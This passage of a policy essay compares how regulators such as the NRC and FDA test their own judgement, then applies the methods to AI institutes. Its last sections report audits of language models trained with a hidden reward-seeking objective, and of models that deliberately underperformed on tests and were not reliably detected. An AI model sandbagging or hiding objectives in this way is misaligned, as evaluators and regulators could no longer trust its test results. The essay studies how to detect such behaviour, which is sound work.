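The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 anyway. It used a faster procedure that allows approval when a drug changes something in the body that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had told the committee that it wasn't using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit, so members never voted on whether removing amyloid was a good enough reason to approve the drug. Three of them resigned in protest.

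A congressional investigation in 2022 criticised the FDA for working unusually closely with Biogen and for failing to record some of their contacts properly. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, had already decided to pay for the drug only in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024, before completing the further trial the FDA had required.

The committee may have been wrong about the drug's effects. Two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed the disease modestly in trials, so the FDA's reasoning about amyloid was at least plausible. The process still failed, because the agency changed the basis for its decision after the outside experts had given their advice. A better rule would require the agency to return to the committee before approving a product for a reason its members haven't considered.

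### Dissent inside the NRC

Outside reviewers see only what an agency shows them, while its own staff may notice a problem in the raw data months earlier. The NRC has two formal procedures for employees who disagree with their colleagues or managers. Under one of them, an employee who has to sign a document before a decision can refuse and explain why. Managers then summarise the concern in their own words, and the employee confirms that the managers have understood it.

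After a decision, an NRC employee can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC appoints a small panel to examine it, usually including one member from a list the employee suggests. A senior manager decides what to do after reading the panel's report, and the employee can appeal. The NRC can publish the records if the employee agrees.

The first procedure seems better at preventing mistakes, since nobody has yet announced a decision they would have to reverse. The second gives the employee a more thorough hearing, but it can be very slow. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to a policy that let plants keep running with some cracked steam generator tubes, which are thin tubes that hold back radioactive water. The dispute lasted until 2001, when the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, acting as the review panel, said several of his concerns deserved more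 work but didn't ask the NRC to abandon the policy.

In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. A panel rejected his case the next year and his appeal failed, but there has been no large earthquake since to test who was right.

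Some employees have bypassed the procedures. In 2016 seven NRC engineers petitioned their own agency as private citizens because they thought it was acting too slowly on an electrical fault that could disable a plant's safety equipment. An internal study two years later reported that some employees who had raised disagreements believed their careers had suffered. These cases don't show how often dissent succeeds, and an agency's decision to accept or reject a dissent doesn't prove whether the employee was right.

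*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) collected the views of former NRC officials. One former branch chief said that many significant concerns might have gone unaddressed without the procedure for differing professional opinions. But participants complained that the procedure could take years and require as much effort for trivial issues as for serious ones. Lutz and Cole recommend matching the effort to the safety significance of each case and settling more disagreements early.

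That would save time, but employees often file a dissent because they think an issue is more serious than their managers do. If the same managers decide how serious it is, they can dismiss the objection before anyone examines it. Lutz and Cole list 26 former positions, most of them commissioners' or managers' jobs and only one an engineer's, so they may have heard more about the burden of handling dissents than about the difficulty of getting one considered. A panel member suggested by the employee could rate the seriousness instead.

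### Comparing the checks

| Check | Who appoints the reviewers | Do they see raw data and models? | Must the agency answer? | Before the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor committee: new reactors | NRC commissioners | Partly, including some staff audits | No duty to follow the advice | Yes |
| Reactor committee: NRC research | NRC commissioners | Mostly briefings and reports | It did, in general terms | Sometimes |
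| Lewis review | NRC | Yes | No, but it did | No, three years after the study |
| International mission | UN nuclear agency, at the host's invitation | Little plant data | No | Not tied to a decision |
| FAA's internal review | FAA | Yes | Officials made the decision themselves | Yes |
| National Academies' review | National Academies, at Congress's request | Mainly the method | No duty to follow the advice | No |
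| Fed's validation staff | Fed | Yes | Developers must | Yes |
| Fed's outside council | Fed | Partly | No | Usually |
| Watchdog audits of the Fed | Independent of the Fed's model staff | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Public comment on Fed models | Anyone can take part | Models, but not banks' confidential data | Yes, on significant points | Yes |
| FDA committee | FDA | Mostly summaries | No duty to follow the vote | Yes |
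| NRC differing opinion | NRC, with a suggestion from the employee | Usually | Yes | No |

Agencies tend to choose the reviewers who report before a decision, because they can call on people they already know at short notice. More independent reviewers, such as Congress or an auditor, usually arrive afterwards, often only because something has gone wrong. Public comment allows independent review before a decision, but only of models and data that an agency can safely publish.

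Another way to avoid the trade-off is for somebody outside the agency to appoint a standing committee in advance. The reactor committee has most of what such a committee needs, including staff support and its own legal basis. Parliament or Congress could choose the members of a similar committee for AI, with overlapping terms so that no single government picked them all. The committee would need security clearances, full transcripts of tests and the right to a specific written reply.

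Britain's AISI has no such committee. It said it intended to have METR review its July accident, but an institute that arranges its own review can choose the reviewer and the terms. The EU's panel of scientists can raise an alert before the AI Office acts, although the Commission appoints the panel's members and needn't publish their alerts. The proposed "auditor of auditors" would inspect private AI auditors but wouldn't check the government's judgement.

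A committee couldn't examine every new AI model before release without causing long delays, but it could approve the tests and danger thresholds in advance and examine a sample of the regulator's verdicts soon after the regulator reaches them. Before clearing a model that had crossed a threshold, the regulator would have to give the committee its reasons, including any it thought of after the tests.

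## How agencies test their judgement against known answers and later events

The members of such a committee would probably have trained in the same field as the regulator's own experts, and might share their assumptions. An agency can avoid this problem by testing itself on questions that somebody else already knows the answer to, or by checking what happened after its decisions.

### Scoring experts

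Engineers often have to estimate things that nobody can safely measure, such as how far radioactive dust would spread after an accident. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for finding out whose estimates to trust. He called it the classical model.

The organisers mix the questions they need answered with "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers they know but the experts don't. A seed question might ask for the result of an unpublished experiment. Each expert answers every question with three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

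These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the ranges in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organisers count the actual shares, *s*, and measure how far they depart from the expected ones:

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

An empty range adds nothing to the sum. The organisers then multiply the sum by 2*N*, where *N* is the number of seed questions, as Calleo (2026) sets out in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. The calibration score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom would exceed this figure. This is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

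Here are two invented experts who each answer ten questions:

| Where the true answer fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| *I*(*s*, *p*) | | 0.075 | 0.53 |
| 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) | | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| **Calibration score** | | **0.68** | **0.01** |

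Expert B was overconfident. Half of the true answers fell outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them.

Calibration alone would reward experts for giving uselessly wide ranges, so the method also has an information score. For each question, the organisers take the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. They then measure how much more concentrated an expert's estimate is than an even spread of probability over that interval. Suppose the extended interval for a peak fuel temperature runs from 1,000 to 1,500 °C. An expert who gives 1,200, 1,250 and 1,300 °C scores about 1.15 on this question, while one who gives 1,050, 1,250 and 1,450 °C scores about 0.04.

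Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. If Expert B's information score were twice Expert A's, A would still get about 96% of the weight. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The organisers score the weighted combination as if it were another expert, and choose the cut-off that gives it the best score.

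Many experts are bad at judging their own uncertainty. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collected 49 studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom had a calibration score below 0.05. These experts had been chosen for their knowledge of the subject, so a regulator can't assume that its best engineers know how uncertain they should be.

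### Whether good scores carry over to new questions

In early comparisons, performance weighting beat a simple average of the experts in 44 of 45 studies. However, *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons used the method's own scoring formula and tested the weights on the same questions that had produced them. Both choices would favour performance weighting.

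The decision analyst Robert Clemen tried a fairer test. He left out one seed question, calculated the weights from the others and checked how well the combination predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in nine of the 14 studies he examined, which could easily be due to chance.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against the method. The test always shifts weight towards whoever did worst on the missing question. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another thinks it has a 20% chance. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester leaves out one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast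 for the missing tail falls from 50% to 32%.

Colson and Cooke instead calculated the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, for every possible split. Ten questions give 45 splits. Performance weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues later repeated the analysis with more data.

The weighted combinations were still slightly worse calibrated than the simple averages on new questions, with a mean score of 0.43 compared with 0.54. They scored higher overall because they were more informative. This test also relied on the method's own formula, but a different measure provides some support. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 75 million predictions in which the weighted combination's middle value was closer to the truth 74% of the time. Those predictions came from repeatedly splitting the same few dozen studies, so they contain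 far less independent evidence than 75 million separate predictions would.

Another objection is that ten questions are too few. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke and colleagues answered this in part by randomly shuffling the experts' answers within each panel. If differences between experts were just luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce only two or three.

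Some experts are better than others, but a small set of questions may not identify them reliably. In a study that asked 20 experts about melting ice sheets, eight received some weight in at least one split of the questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from none to all of it, depending on which questions the researchers used.

Calleo (2026) points out that the calibration score assumes the seed questions are independent. If eight questions ask about terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, one unexpected global surge could make a well-calibrated expert wrong on all of them. In simulations with strongly linked questions, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. In three real studies, Calleo estimates that 18–21 questions contained only as much information as 11–13 independent ones. The estimates depend heavily on how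 one models the links.

The NRC and the EU used the classical model in the 1990s to study the consequences of reactor accidents. A regulator could also use the calibration score on its own staff. The NRC's researchers already predict what a test rig will do before they run it, so they could add 5%, 50% and 95% values to each prediction. AI evaluators could do the same before testing a new model. After a few dozen varied predictions, the agency would know whether its staff's ranges were usually too narrow. The results would be weaker evidence of how well staff judge a disaster that has never happened, because nobody can write a seed question about one.

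### Blind samples for laboratories

Laboratories have a simpler check, called proficiency testing. An organiser prepares a batch of identical samples, such as water with a known amount of lead, and sends them to many laboratories. Each measures its sample and reports the result. The organiser then calculates a z-score:

*z* = (reported value − assigned value) / σ

The assigned value is the organiser's best estimate of the true amount, and σ is the error the organiser considers normal for a competent laboratory. If the assigned value for lead in the water is 10 micrograms per litre and σ is 1, a laboratory that reports 12.5 has a z-score of 2.5. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score below −3 or above 3 is a failure, and any other score is a warning.

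The z-score is only as reliable as the assigned value. An organiser who mixed the sample knows what is in it. For some materials nobody knows the true amount, so organisers use the participants' average as the assigned value. If most of the laboratories use the same faulty method, they will get good scores, and a laboratory with a better method may fail.

Laboratories may also take more care with samples they recognise as tests. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control reached this conclusion in a 1985 report on 13 laboratories that tested urine for drugs. They had sent in prepared samples through clinics, so that the samples looked like those of ordinary patients. The laboratories' error rates on samples containing barbiturates ranged from 11% to 94%.

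An organisation can disguise test samples from its own staff, though this takes more work. The quality team at Houston's forensic laboratory slips mock evidence into the analysts' normal caseload. Between 2015 and 2018 it submitted more than 900 such samples, and the analysts recognised only about 50 as tests.

Nuclear regulators and their expert institutes can test their computer models in exercises organised by the Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body. Teams from different countries calculate the outcome of the same experiment, sometimes before they see the results. A team that does badly learns that its model, or the way it uses the model, needs work. But the experiment takes place in a scaled-down rig, so a good prediction doesn't prove that the model is accurate for a full-size reactor.

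### Near misses at nuclear plants

In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they closed off the leak in time. Eighteen months later, almost the same sequence destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island. The NRC had information about the earlier event but did not act on it in time.

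In 1979 the NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the Lewis review had recommended, to study such events systematically. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the programme ranks events by how likely they were to lead to core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel).

The analysts start with a computer model of the plant that lists the combinations of failures that could damage the core. They change the model to match what happened, then recalculate the probability of core damage. Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. Both events happened, so the analysts give them a probability of 100%. They still give everything that worked some chance of failing. If the second generator fails 5% of the time and the last backup pump fails 10% of the time, the conditional probability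 of core damage is 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200. The analysts would raise this figure if whatever stopped the first generator might also have stopped the second.

A safety system can be broken for months without being needed. The analysts then calculate how much the fault increased the risk over that time. In a 2024 case at the FitzPatrick plant in New York State, a failed gasket caused an oil leak in an emergency generator, and the NRC lists the fault as lasting 195 days. If, for example, losing the generator raised the rate of core damage from two to five per 100,000 reactor-years, the fault would have added about 16 in a million to the probability of core damage over those 195 days. The NRC counts any fault that adds at least one in a million as a precursor, so this one would qualify.

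These events give the agency far more data than accidents do and let it check its overall estimates. If each of 100 reactors has a one in 10,000 chance of core damage in a year, the conditional probabilities for all the events in a typical year should add up to very roughly 1%. A much higher total would suggest that the official estimate is too low.

The first results, published in 1982, covered 1969 to 1979 and implied between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 30 times the rate in the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. A few events, including Three Mile Island, accounted for most of the total, and an industry body argued that the estimate was much too high. The estimate was still an early warning that the 1975 study might have been too optimistic.

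Later comparisons were more reassuring about the models. In the mid-2000s the NRC's staff reported that most precursors involved combinations of failures that the plants' risk models already contained. But around 30% began with an event or involved a kind of failure that the plant's model did not explicitly include. These cases are more useful to a regulator than the total number of precursors, because they show which possibilities its experts overlooked.

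The NRC also uses the programme to assess how well its existing work is going. Events at the Davis-Besse plant show why that matters. In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the lids of reactors like Davis-Besse's and wanted plants to inspect the lids by the end of the year. Its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. In March, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid, leaving only a steel liner about a centimetre thick. Because the lid held, the decision to wait would have looked like a success if judged by the accident record. But the NRC's precursor analysis later estimated that the plant's problems had added about six in 1,000 to the probability of core damage over a year, and government auditors criticised the risk estimate behind the delay.

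However, precursor analysis can't fully check the risk models because it uses them. If a model overestimates how often operators correct a mistake, it will underestimate both the overall risk and the danger of each near miss. The programme can reveal a new way for an accident to begin, but it relies on the model to estimate what might have happened next.

AI bodies have near misses to study too, such as AISI's accident in July 2026. They could count how many safeguards failed and how many remained, but nobody has reliable failure rates for them, so a figure like one in 200 would be mostly guesswork.

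### Safety problems after drug approval

Regulators that approve many products can check what later happened to them. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) found that 32% of the 222 new medicines the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010 later had a safety event.

Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, gives the details. Over a median of 11.7 years, there were 123 events:

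- 61 new boxed warnings, which are the most prominent warnings on a medicine's label;
- 59 safety messages from the FDA to doctors or the public;
- three withdrawals.

The FDA was not necessarily wrong to approve the medicines that later had safety problems, which made up a third of its approvals. Most of them stayed on sale, because doctors could use them more safely once they knew about the problem. Even the three that were withdrawn, just over 1% of all the medicines, may have been reasonable to approve on the evidence available at the time.

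Some side effects will inevitably come to light only after a drug is approved. The Hospitalist reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the 3/*n* rule, a trial of 1,000 people could miss a side effect that harms one patient in 500. The FDA could run much longer trials to find it, but patients would wait longer for drugs that are mostly beneficial.

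The 32% could also understate undiscovered harm. It includes only problems that somebody noticed and the FDA acted on, so an agency that stopped looking for side effects would appear to improve. It also leaves out wrongful refusals, as any record of approved products does.

Comparisons between types of approval are more informative. Medicines had more safety events if the FDA approved them close to its deadline or through the accelerated procedure it later used for aducanumab. Those it reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of events. Deadline pressure may have led to careless decisions, but difficult cases also take longer, so they are more likely to reach the deadline. The study can't separate these explanations, but the FDA can use the results to choose which decisions to look at again.

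A regulator would learn more if it recorded its expectations when it approved a medicine, so that it could check its calibration later. If its reviewers gave each of 40 medicines a 25% chance of needing a serious new warning within ten years, and 20 needed one, the reviewers were too confident in the medicines' safety, even if every approval was defensible.

AI regulators could keep similar records, and wouldn't need to wait ten years to check them. Before a release, they could write down their estimate of the chance that somebody would break the model's safeguards within three months, or that users would discover a dangerous ability the tests had missed.

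### Joint tests of the same AI model

AI institutes have begun to test the same models and compare results, much as laboratories do with a shared sample. In December 2024 the American and British institutes published a joint report on o1, an OpenAI model they had tested before its release. They worked together on methods but ran separate tests. The hacking results in US AISI and UK AISI (2024) look quite different:

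| Hacking test | o1 | Best of the other models tested |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |
| UK: challenges for a technical non-expert | 79% | 90% |
| UK: challenges for a cybersecurity apprentice | 46% | 46% |

The o1 model looked like an advance on the American test, but it did no better than an existing model on the British tests, and did worse on the easier challenges. Either institute working alone might have given its government a misleading picture.

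The difference has several possible causes, and because they were all present at once, nobody can tell how much each one mattered. The American challenges were all public, so models might have seen solutions during training, while 32 of the 47 British ones were private. The early version of o1 also had trouble using software tools, and the institutes adapted their set-ups to help it, which they warned could affect the results. Chance may also have played a part. By the formula in their report, a score of 45% on 40 challenges has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so o1's ten-point lead on the American test is weak evidence.

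The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, has tried to hold more of these things constant. In its first joint exercise, in 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes found that small differences in method could affect the results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later exercise with participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants were more interested in finding problems with their methods than in ranking models.

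Britain led the work on hacking, which included analysing how bugs in the test computers and changes to the instructions affected the results. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. It ran the same tasks on two AI agents in English and eight other languages, and the other institutes helped judge the agents' actions. The software tools in these tasks were simulated, so a mistake couldn't hurt anyone outside the test.

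Much of the difficulty was in deciding what counted as safe. An agent passed if it refused to find a user a fake passport, and failed if it refused a harmless request. Other tasks were harder to judge, such as one where the user asks the agent to post messages from a file and one of them contains a password. The agent should leave it out or ask what to do. Two institutes that marked such cases differently could report different safety scores for the same behaviour.

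Two other AI models also judged each agent's work, and the institutes measured how often these models disagreed with human judges. But the human judges could see the models' verdicts when they made their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. The disagreement rate could therefore understate how often the models were wrong. One of the two models also supported only English, according to its developer.

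Seah and colleagues could have made this check stronger by hiding the AI verdicts until the people had finished. Even then, joint testing would lack a known answer, which the best laboratory tests have because the organiser adds, for example, a known amount of lead to water. Nobody knows the true extent of a new model's abilities, so if every institute gives it the same score, they may all have missed the same thing.

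### Models with a planted trait

Researchers can create a known answer by training a model to have a hidden flaw, and then ask other people to find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to seek high scores from the automated systems that rate AI answers during training, even when this made its answers worse for users. Four teams who didn't know about this objective then had three days to investigate the model.

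Three of the teams found it, using their access to both the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team could only use the model as an ordinary customer would, and failed. Institutes that can only talk to a model should therefore worry about what they are missing, although one team's failure is weak evidence.

AISI ran a harder exercise in 2025 with the research group FAR.AI. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Extra training usually brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that hadn't been underperforming, so using it for detection would have caused false alarms.

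AISI could measure those false alarms because it included honest models. If every model in an exercise has a planted flaw, an auditor who always reports a problem will get a perfect score. AISI also deserves credit for publishing a result that made its own detection methods look weak.

An institute can't reliably estimate how much it misses from either exercise. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. If an institute examined 30 different models with planted flaws and missed three, it could estimate its miss rate at 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%.

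An institute could use planted flaws to estimate how many real ones it has missed. Suppose it finds 16 of 20 planted flaws in a set of models, along with eight real ones. If it finds real flaws at the same 80% rate, there were probably about ten, and it missed about two.

This calculation is accurate only if real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. People in an exercise know there may be something to find, so they may search harder than they would in a routine test. An institute could deal with this as Houston's forensic laboratory does, by slipping the altered models into its normal work without telling the evaluators.

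Making the flaws themselves realistic is harder. Designers can plant only flaws that they can imagine and know how to train into a model, but the most dangerous real flaws may be ones that nobody has thought of. An institute could ask outsiders to design some flaws, and could base others on problems that were discovered only after a model's release. The second kind would be especially useful, because at least one real evaluation has missed them.
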